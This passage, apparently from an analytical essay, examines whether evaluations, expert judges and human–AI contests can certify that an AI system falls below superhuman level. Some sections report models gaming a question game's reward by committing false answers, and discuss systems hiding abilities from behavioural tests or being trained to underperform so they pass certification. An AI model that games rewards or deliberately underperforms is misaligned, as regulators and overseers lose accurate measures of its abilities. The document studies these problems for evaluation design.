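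The proposer gets a larger reward when the solvers disagree more, which can be measured by the variance of their probabilities. If five solvers state 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.15. If they all state 0.5, it is zero. The proposer therefore gets no reward for a question like "What number am I thinking of?", since sensible solvers would all admit that they don't know.

A solver's penalty is the squared difference between the probability it gives for yes and the committed answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the answer is yes, a probability of 0.9 results in a penalty of 0.01, and a probability of 0.1 results in 0.81. A solver that always outputs 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 each time. The final ranking weights a model's results in the two roles equally.

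Han and colleagues tried this with 11 models from five providers, in ten games of 20 rounds each. In one version the proposers wrote short computer programs and committed to the output, and in another they wrote questions in ordinary language. The two versions produced similar rankings. SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on a group of standard benchmarks, 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions) and 0.61 with a set of school mathematics problems. But with only 11 models, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.97.

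The scoring rewarded dishonesty. In the version with programs, 87% of the committed answers matched the program's actual output, but the false ones earned the proposer 2.4 times as much, possibly because some solvers worked out the correct output while others expected a trick. GPT-5.5, which came first, was also the least honest proposer. When Han and colleagues let models see who had written each question, some solvers stopped working on the question and predicted the answer from the proposer's habits. One player had repeatedly asked whether the current year was 2025 and committed to yes, so another model answered yes with complete confidence. A law about performance on cognitive tasks would probably not be intended to cover skill at this kind of guessing.

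The more basic problem for a certificate is that the ranking only compares the models with each other, so the whole group could be below the best humans or above them. If all 11 became far more capable and wrote correspondingly harder questions, the ranking could stay the same.

A person could join the game in place of one model, and would write 20 questions and answer about 100 in each game. At 15 minutes per question written and five per question answered, ten games would take each person about 133 hours. Ten experts would cost roughly $400,000 at $300 an hour.

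But the human players' place in the ranking would depend on the kinds of questions the models wrote. A proposer can earn a high reward by writing a question that all the models can answer and no person can, such as one about the behaviour of an obscure programming function. Many such questions would push the human players down the ranking, and a system could appear superhuman because it answered trivia correctly. If the proposers instead wrote questions that people answer easily and models don't, the same system could appear to be below superhuman level.

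### Where such tests could clear a system

Optimisation and competitive programming are the most promising fields. Contestants have already produced graded results, computers do the scoring, and the best possible score is unknown but usually higher than the top contestants' scores. The main expenses would be writing problems that no model has seen and offering prizes large enough to attract the best people.

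A mathematics test is possible but more expensive. A certifier could enlarge First Proof to include perhaps 30 unpublished problems that top mathematicians solve about half the time. To measure that success rate, ten mathematicians might each spend 40 hours on every problem. That is 12,000 hours, or $3.6 million at $300 an hour, and the cost would be about three times as high if only one problem in three has the right difficulty. Thirty problems would also detect only a large gap in success rates, such as 50% against 27%. Detecting a gap of 50% against 45% would take about 600 problems. Referees would also have to mark a new set of proofs for every new system.

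In laboratory science and engineering, a single task at the level of the best people can take a team months. Testers could measure smaller steps, such as planning an experiment or analysing its results, but a system might fall short on some steps and still do well on the whole project.

How much these differences matter depends on the breadth of the prohibition. If a law prohibits only systems that match humans on *all* tasks, a shortfall in competitive programming could be enough to clear a system. Under a broader prohibition, the system would also have to fall short in fields such as law, management and writing, where neither a program nor a formal proof can check the answer. Epoch suggests entering AI systems in processes where people already judge each other's work, such as prizes for conference papers or short stories. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the official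 judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. This kind of judging works as long as the judges can recognise work better than their own.

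## Human judges who are weaker than the system they grade

David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that experts often fail to recognise work better than their own. He thinks that for many tasks, nobody would notice when an AI system became superhuman, by which he means far better than the top humans.

He asks readers to imagine testers in 1970 who want to track progress in chess programs. Grandmasters pick the best move in each position, and the testers count how often a program finds it. This ranks programs sensibly for decades but fails by the late 1990s, when programs sometimes find better moves than the grandmasters and lose marks for them. In reality, people ranked chess programs by having them play games, but most kinds of work have no objective winner.

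His medical example is a system that detects cancers on scans where no doctor can. Suppose that 1,000 scans include 50 cancers that doctors can see and ten that they can't, and the system flags all 60. If the doctors' reading is the answer key, the system is scored as making ten mistakes and the doctors as making none.

In both examples the experts' own answers are the answer key, so every departure from them counts against the system, and it can't outscore the experts. Testers can avoid this by asking judges to compare two finished pieces of work, because people can often recognise the merit of work they couldn't have produced. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found, and a grandmaster who dislikes a move may change his mind when he sees the next ten. Manheim's argument is much stronger when judges can't see the merit in the work itself, as with an unusual prescription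 that could be either brilliant or dangerous.

Manheim says that if a system prescribed better treatments than doctors would, doctors would reject them and "would not be able to tell at all". That goes too far, since a randomised trial could show that the treatments were better, although doctors would first have to agree to give treatments they believe are wrong. He also overstates in concluding that in most fields we won't know, because a system that is far better at many things will probably show it in ways people can see. But a certifier has a problem even if judges miss only some of the system's best work, because each miss makes the system look weaker than it is.

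### How judges' errors change a win rate

Suppose a judge compares a system's work with a top expert's and picks the better one with probability $q$. If the system's work is truly better in a share $w$ of cases, its observed win rate is

$$qw + (1-q)(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

For a system that is truly better in 90% of cases, this gives:

| Judge picks the better work | Observed win rate |
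|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 90% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% |

Judges who are right more than half the time shrink the system's measured lead but don't reverse it. If the threshold for superhuman is a 50% win rate, enough comparisons will still put the system on the correct side. But if the law prohibits only systems that beat the best humans on at least 75% of tasks, the same judges can clear systems that the law prohibits. When judges are right 70% of the time ($q = 0.7$), even a system that is better on every task wins only about 70% of its comparisons, so with enough comparisons the test would clear every system.

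When $q$ is 0.5, the system looks equal to the experts, and below 0.5 it looks worse. At $q = 0.4$, about 235 comparisons would usually be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the system wins less than half the time. Running more comparisons would only make it more certain that the system is wrongly cleared as below superhuman level.

Experienced judges are unlikely to do worse than chance overall, but they may recognise one kind of merit much better than another. Suppose they choose correctly 90% of the time when the human's work is better and 40% of the time when the system's is. If the system is weak and its work is better in one case in ten, the judges are right 85% of the time and seem reliable. If its work is better in nine cases out of ten, they are right 45% of the time and give it a win rate of 37%.

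*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for unequal error rates of this kind. In the example, the tester subtracts the 10% rate at which judges wrongly prefer the system from the observed 37%, then divides by $0.4 + 0.9 - 1$ to recover the true 90%. But to learn the error rates, the tester needs a set of cases with trusted human verdicts, and for work at the level of the best humans, those verdicts are in doubt. Using rates from weaker systems could give a badly wrong result, as the example shows. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that testers must justify using one calibration for several models, and that when two sides are nearly level, a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

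### How far experts agree

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests to rely on expert judges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the models and a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human in 47.6% of cases.

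Pairs of experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

These figures don't show how often the experts were right. Leaving ties aside, suppose each expert picks the better work with probability $q$ and their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 71% if $q$ is about 82% or about 18%. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish experts who are usually right from experts who are usually wrong. If their mistakes aren't independent, for example because they all learned the same mistaken rule at university, they can always agree and still be wrong every time.

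Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so it seems likely to fall as systems approach the experts' level, where a certifier needs it most. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed more experts the work on which GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings put GPT-5's version ahead.

The graders may also have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Presentation also affected the grades, since a prompt that mostly told GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons for plain text and 48% for PowerPoint files. The tasks also differed between file types, so layout may explain only part of the gap.

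Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval has no "upper limit" because testers can replace the human work with work from increasingly strong models. Testers could then still rank the models, but judges who are right 82% of the time can't give any system an expected win rate above 82%, whatever they compare it with.

More recent studies find a similar level of agreement on questions of quality. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote follow-ups to scientists' papers, and the scientists read them. Automated grading matched the scientists every time on whether a follow-up had taken the requested direction. It matched them 64–69% of the time, depending on how the results were averaged, on whether the follow-up came anywhere near the original in quality or impact.

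*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a protocol for testing AI in companies, uses a grade only if the judges' agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If wins and losses are equally common, that means agreeing 80% of the time, more often than GDPval's experts did. When agreement is below 0.6, the testers revise the marking scheme. A clearer scheme may well make the judges more accurate, but testers can also raise agreement by dropping whatever experts disagree about, which might include the system's best work.

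### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof in Lean can be checked without relying on a judge's opinion about whether the argument is correct. Only about 42% of the main results in the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

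A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on, and it revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were significant, and only one of those had been formally verified.

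Some experts' reactions resemble the ones Manheim predicts. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI rubbish and says he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Bad writing is a fault in a paper, but any test of mathematical ability counts a correct proof as a failure if the referee deletes it.

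Judges also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI published its attempts at the First Proof problems in February, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that experts had judged one of them incorrect after the company had been confident in it.

Accepting only formal proofs would prevent such mistakes but would cause more false clearances. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the October manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but a certifier who accepted only results with a Lean version would have scored 58% of the main results as failures.

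Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. So a mathematician still has to judge whether the system has outdone people and check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

With those checks, a Lean proof can show that a system outperforms the best mathematicians on a problem they couldn't solve. To show that the system is below their level, a certifier would again need problems that the mathematicians can solve.

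### Waiting for the outcome

Real outcomes can show whether a system is better or worse than the people it is compared with. In the scan example, if the ten invisible cancers become visible within a year, the records will show that the doctors missed ten of the 60 and the system missed none. Testers can avoid the wait by using old scans from patients whose later history they know, as long as the system hasn't seen that history in training.

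Old records are much less useful for judging treatments, since nobody knows how a patient would have done on a treatment they never received. A trial would answer the question, but it could be large and slow. If 90% of patients survive five years under the best doctors' advice and 89% under the system's, showing that the system is worse takes about 11,600 patients in each group. The result would take more than five years, and meanwhile the patients in the system's group would depend on an uncertified system.

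The conditions can also hide what a system can do. Manheim points out that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers but have to obey the speed limit. Nobody can tell from their record whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. Outcomes are most useful for certification in diagnosis and short-range forecasting, where people and the system can answer the same questions and the correct answers are already recorded or will soon be known.

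### Checks that need no correct answer

Testers can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing what is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for answers that contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, although the tester doesn't know which.

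They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but 0% after Black played the move it recommended. A superhuman engine can therefore contradict itself in ways a beginner would notice, so contradictions alone don't show that a system is below the best humans. Consistency doesn't show that it is above them either, because a forecaster who says 50% to everything is perfectly consistent.

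Counting contradictions does put an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a system answers pairs of yes-or-no questions, with no question in more than one pair, and contradicts itself on 30% of the pairs. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at most 85% of its answers are right. If the best humans were known to get 90% right on those questions, the system would be below them in that test. But consistency checks can't establish the human score, because people can be consistent and wrong. The limit also applies only to the answers the system gave, and a better harness that caught the contradictions might raise it.

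### Dividing a judgement among specialists

A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient and still be sure that it isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such partial judgements to grade multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. For each question, the tester picks one of the $K$ options at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the tester records whether the system avoided that option. When the system avoids a share $r$ of the rejected options, its accuracy is estimated as

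$$(K-1)\,r - (K-2).$$

With four options and $r = 0.9$, the estimate is 70%.

A tester learns less from a rejected option than from a correct answer, so the method needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many questions for the same precision, where $K$ is the number of options per question and $A$ is the system's true accuracy. To show that a system with a true accuracy of 75% is below humans who score 80%, a tester using four-option questions would need about 1,700 questions with one rejected option each, instead of 460 with known correct answers.

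This method can in principle establish that a system is below the best humans, because it gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy and people can take the same test. However, it relies on specialists recognising every case in their own field. If they miss 15% of those cases, the method estimates a perfect system's accuracy at about 86%, so evaluators could wrongly certify it as below superhuman level. Dividing the work among specialists doesn't help with a cancer that none of them can see.

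In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves that a judge's verdict can't depend on a difference the judge doesn't perceive, and that a panel can tell apart any two cases that at least one member can. A panel whose members perceive different things can therefore be more discerning than its best member. But a system that makes finer distinctions than the whole panel can hide them, so Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can't show that a system lacks an ability unless the system cooperates.

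### Judges with help from AI

Some AI judges learn to imitate experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that such judges, when tested on political content, agreed with the experts' consensus about as closely as experts agree with one another. This saves a lot of expert time, but the judges also learn the experts' blind spots.

*EnterpriseVal* has an AI judge score everything and experts score a small random sample, then adjusts the AI's average by the average difference between their scores on that sample. If the AI judge gives a system a win rate of 60% but scores it eight points higher than the experts do on the sample, the corrected figure is 52%. This works however inaccurate the AI judge is, but it brings the score into line with the experts' opinion. If the experts undervalue the system by ten points, its true win rate is 62%.

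An AI assistant might help more by pointing out things the judge can check. A chess engine could show a grandmaster why the move he rejected wins. In debate, another proposed method, AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. If such help raised $q$ from 0.6 to 0.8, the win rate of a system that is truly better in 90% of cases would rise from 58% to 74%.

If an assistant reveals merit that the human judges missed, the certifier has good grounds to refuse a certificate. If it finds none, there may still be some, especially if the assistant is weaker than the system under test. A stronger general assistant might itself be superhuman and therefore illegal. Aguirre's proposal would allow a narrow one, like the chess engine, but few fields have anything comparable.

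## Contests against the best humans

A contest avoids the problem of weak judges, because the rules decide who has won. If a program checkmates the world champion, it doesn't matter whether any spectator understood its moves. The tester also gets a human baseline without extra work, since the champion plays the same game.

### From results to ratings

The usual scale for game results is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the formula predicts an average score per game of

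$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 50 points predicts a score of 57%, 100 points 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. This is the item response curve again, with an opponent in place of a task. One unit on that scale equals about 174 Elo points.

A short match gives very little information about the difference between two players' ratings. If each player wins three of six games, the exact 95% interval for that difference runs from 350 points in one player's favour to 350 in the other's. Even a 6–0 win shows with 95% confidence only that the winner is at least 75 points stronger.

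If a system is exactly as strong as the world champion, a tester needs about 300 games, with no draws, to have an 80% chance of ruling out with 95% confidence that it is 50 rating points stronger. Draws make the total score less variable, so about 150 games are enough if half are drawn. A certificate has to show that the system is worse than the champion, though, and this test would show only that it isn't much better. Showing that it is worse, again with no draws, takes about 300 games if the system is really 50 points weaker, 77 if it is 100 points weaker and 21 if it is 200 points weaker.

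A champion who played one slow game a day would need ten months to play 300 games. Faster games would save time, but computers usually do better against people when both sides have less time, so the result might not hold for slow games. The tester could also divide the games among several strong players, because their ratings are on the same scale. This works only if ratings predict the result of every pairing, which they sometimes fail to do when one player is a machine.

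### Chess, Go and poker

In 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's Deep Blue by four points to two. The next year an improved Deep Blue won a six-game rematch by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. That score corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, with a 95% interval of very roughly −140 to +310. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn. The match therefore set a lower bound on Deep Blue's strength, by showing that it could beat the champion in serious games, but didn't show that it was the better player. IBM retired the machine before anyone could measure its strength more precisely.

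In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. By the same arithmetic, AlphaGo could still have been about 110 Elo points weaker than Lee. A later version settled the question around the following new year by beating leading professionals 60–0 in a series of fast online games. That result puts it at least 500 Elo points above those opponents at that pace, with 95% confidence.

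Poker needs far more games because the cards are a matter of luck. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals over 20 days. The organisers dealt each set of cards twice, at separate tables, and gave a professional at one table the cards that Libratus held at the other, so much of the luck cancelled out.

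Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Suppose the result of one hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds even after this correction. The standard error of the average is then 0.19 after 6,000 hands, which is larger than the average itself, and 0.043 after all 120,000. The full match was long enough to show that Libratus was better than those four players at that form of poker. An earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015, but the margin could still have been due to luck.

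### Programming and mathematics since 2025

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. At the 2025 World Finals, the winning team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems, and the next two teams solved ten each (CPHOF, 2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2025) says it needed nine submissions for the hardest problem and one for each of the others.

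A lead of one problem is very weak evidence that the system was better than the winning team. A regulator could still refuse a certificate because of this result if the developer has to prove that the system is below superhuman level.

OpenAI said the system worked under the same conditions as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Some competitive programmers doubted this. In a forum thread that jonathanirvings (2025) started, one quoted a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

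The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo are a harder test because the opponents are among the world's best programmers, not only students. In the heuristic division, each contestant works on one open-ended optimisation problem. In 2025 Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model finished ahead of the other 11 finalists.

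A year later OpenAI won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to help people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithmic division, where problems have exact solutions, the system scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) add up to 8,300, so the system got the maximum score and might have solved harder problems too.

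The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built specially for the 2026 contest scored 535.4 out of 600. The top human score was 498.27, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their systems earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks, so their scores don't distinguish the systems from those seven. An investor also reported full marks for four other models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that he ran that test himself and used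 AI agents to mark the answers.

The conditions for the AI systems were as follows:

| Contest | Time | Tools and other limits | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC 2025 | Same five hours as the students | Could run code, no internet | OpenAI, in Willison and The Decoder |
| AtCoder heuristic, 2025 | Same ten hours as the finalists | No human help | The Decoder |
| AtCoder algorithm, 2026 | Seven-hour contest | No internet | Understanding AI and The Decoder |
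| IOI 2026 | Same as the students | Same limits on internet use and submissions | Ginsburg |
| IMO 2026 | A time limit, starting after the human exam | No human help | The Straits Times |

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) says that nobody could submit solutions to the contest between 22:00 and 08:00. The break let people sleep, but a program could presumably keep working through it.

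None of these accounts lists equal computing power among the conditions. OpenAI's entry in the 2026 algorithmic division included a small harness for using more computation on each problem, but The Decoder does not give its cost. Sakana AI reported spending $1,300 on computing for another contest, an AtCoder heuristic competition in which its agent finished ahead of 804 people. That amount would pay for a little over four hours of a person's time at $300 an hour. A regulator would need a figure like this for every contest if the law compared people and machines at equal cost, but could use the results as they stand if the law ignored cost.

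### Forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting contests score predictions against what later happens. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs such contests, said in February that AI systems were not yet better than its professional forecasters, but projected that they would surpass them by mid-2027. In September an AI won the company's seasonal Metaculus Cup, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is a separate test from the comparison with the professionals, so the projection could still prove right.

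Conditions in the Cup were far from equal. Some of the companies behind the AI forecasters combine several models or use data that others can't easily get. They can also test a system on past events, giving it only the information available beforehand, and adjust their instructions based on its forecasts. The human competitors could also use AI for research, so their results aren't a reliable measure of how well people forecast without it.

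The number of AI entries also matters. If 60% of the strong entries were AI systems that were no better than the people, we would expect them to take about three of the top five places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its writer, who works with Preseen, one of the AI forecasting companies, still thinks the systems are now close to skilled human forecasters, partly because the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found in July that they had probably reached parity on its own benchmark.

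No suitable contest existed for persuasion, so researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions created one. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a debater or an AI. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

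Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Because the test measures how far people's opinions moved, no judge has to decide who argued better. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. This coaching raised their effect by only one point, which could have been chance.

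The AI systems had an advantage in length and speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human length and speed, they tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). The systems were therefore either clearly better than the best debaters or level with them, depending on whether speed counts as part of the skill. A regulator who cares about what a system could do in the world should count speed, because nobody who uses AI for persuasion has to slow it down.

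### What a defeat proves

A program can lose because the tester holds it back, as in the Deep Fritz example. Go programs have also lost to much weaker players while running at superhuman settings. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be stronger than any human.

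A Go program that loses to amateurs can still beat KataGo. It lures KataGo into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones is about to be captured, and KataGo doesn't defend them in time. Human experts learned to use this attack without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

Elo ratings can't describe these results. The program that beats KataGo in 97% of games would be rated about 600 points above it, yet that program loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. If a tester had let a human expert play 300 games against KataGo using the same trick, KataGo would probably have lost most of them. The tester would then have concluded with high statistical confidence that KataGo was below human level, and more games would only have increased confidence in this wrong conclusion.

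Later work suggests that the weakness is difficult to remove. KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply. That is lower than before, so the training helped. The finding concerns Go programs of a particular type, and language models may have different weaknesses, but a system clearly doesn't need to be unbeatable to be superhuman.

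A trick that beats a general system in one kind of contest may not help people against its abilities in other fields. A legislature could reply that people can control a system they can beat, so it should be legal, and that might make sense for a system that only plays Go.

An AI system can also lose to humans for more ordinary reasons, such as incomplete elicitation. Ginsburg reports that a small model scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems, below the gold-medal threshold of 438. The same model scored 468 after further training and with a program that repeatedly tested and corrected its solutions. The elicitation gap for the first version was therefore at least 338 points.

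The more humans a system plays, the more likely it is to lose to at least one of them. Suppose a system beats each of 12 champions 80% of the time and plays each of them once. A rule that certified the system as below superhuman level if any champion beat it would do so 93% of the time. The 2025 AtCoder final was similarly treated as a victory for humanity because Dębiak won, although the model outscored everyone else. A fairer rule would name the opponent in advance and count every game.

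### Opponents, preparation and incentives

The people a system competes against may not be the best humans at the task. IMO contestants have to be under 20, and the ICPC and IOI also exclude most adults, so beating their winners doesn't show that a system is better than the best people of any age. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their debaters. Using weaker opponents sets the superhuman line too low, but it also makes a loss stronger evidence that the system isn't superhuman, since better players would presumably have beaten it too.

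Preparation can favour either side. Kasparov complained that IBM wouldn't let him study Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team had studied his whole career and could adjust the program between games. A fair test would give the human plenty of time to practise against the exact version used in the contest, but more practice also makes the human more likely to find a trick like the one that beats KataGo. A certifier should look at how the human won as well as how often, and should be suspicious if all the wins follow the same pattern.

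Both sides can also improve during a long series. Libratus ran extra calculations each night to repair weaknesses that the professionals had found during the day. If a human loses the first 150 games and wins the next 150, the total score is even, although the human is now far ahead. Freezing the program makes it clearer which version the result applies to, but the human can still learn, so the games still aren't independent trials. A few games against each of several opponents would provide more information about ordinary strength than hundreds against one.

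Incentives are a more serious problem. Like the 1978 loss, losses such as those in the 1996 chess match and the 2025 AtCoder final are some evidence of the systems' limits because the developers wanted to win. A developer who needs to certify that a system is below superhuman level wants it to lose, and could leave a known weakness unfixed or train the system to play slightly below its strength.

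The regulator could reduce this risk by giving the system to a rival team, with its own computing budget and a large prize for winning. That would test what someone other than the developer can get out of the system, although the rival would know less about it. Losses from before the law existed would also be useful evidence, as long as they involved the same system and its developer was trying to win.

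The human also needs a reason to try. AtCoder offered an extra prize of 600,000 yen (a few thousand dollars) to anyone who beat the AI and finished first, and the human entrants in the Metaculus Cup shared $5,000. A certificate would be worth far more than these sums to a large AI company, so a regulator would have to pay the champions well and watch for bribes.

### Fields with no contest

Most kinds of work have no contest that a regulator could use. A contest needs rules that determine the result, a fairly short duration, and many people who practise for it. Managers can't run the same company twice under the same conditions, and a research project can take years.

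Testers could use the persuasion study's design to build new contests in some of these fields. They could randomly assign students to human or AI tutors and compare exam results, or randomly assign buyers to human or AI negotiators and compare the prices they get. This would be expensive. About 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders gave Hackenburg and colleagues a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. They tested only typed conversations between strangers, so a system that wins there might still lose to a good speaker in person, or to someone the listener already trusts.

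Contests cover even forecasting only partly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters, but the institute had not yet finished a benchmark to measure this. A certificate based on the experts' opinion would again rely on human judgement that no contest had checked.

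Financial markets are a kind of permanent contest. According to Hindustan Times, one of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck probably contributed a good deal. An AI's losses are even harder to interpret, because the AI may have been unlucky or its owner may have limited what it could bet.

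## How much a model's score rises with better tools, larger budgets and time

A model may fail a test because it had poor tools, a small budget or a bad prompt. Certifying that the model is below superhuman level requires an upper limit on the elicitation gap $g$, the amount its score could rise if these were improved. People who study evaluations disagree about whether anyone can provide such a limit.

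### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, and that more thorough testing of the current kind won't change this. They accept that a success proves an ability, but say testers have no principled way to tell whether elicitation is complete. Further training, better harnesses and new ways of using a model can make it succeed at tasks it used to fail. They add that a system with only some of the skills for a task might pick up the rest from information it encounters while working.

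In one example, now mostly of historical interest, GPT-4 Turbo was tested on finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw. At first it exploited 5% of the flaws. With a new harness called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. In older work, improvements made after training let models match much larger ones.

The premise about completeness rules out certainty about $g$. But Barnett and Thiergart also say that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. Whether that is true depends on how large elicitation gaps usually are. If expert teams had spent years retesting 50 earlier models and never raised a score by more than ten points, a tester would have good reason to expect a small gap for the next model, even without proof.

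They allow one exception, for human misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting abilities. If a system acts on its own, the relevant limit is what it can do, which may be more than any evaluator has found.

### Forecasting a range instead

Some evaluators concede that no test can guarantee what a model will never do, but think they can forecast a range. They would record the money, staff time and computing they had spent on elicitation, and use past gains to estimate what ten or a hundred times as much would add. They would also allow for several years of better techniques. If the 95% upper limit of the forecast reached the superhuman threshold, the regulator would treat the model as superhuman.

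A record of past forecasts would be the best evidence for or against this approach. ARC Evals, now called METR, proposed two suitable checks in its elicitation guidelines. In one, a second team tries to beat the first team's score with the same model. In the other, evaluators later compare the projected performance with what people achieved. If the 95% limits are sound, about one model in 20 should eventually exceed its limit, which counts as a miss. Five misses in 20 independent cases would be strong evidence against the limits, since sound limits would produce five or more only about 0.3% of the time. No misses in 59 such cases would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

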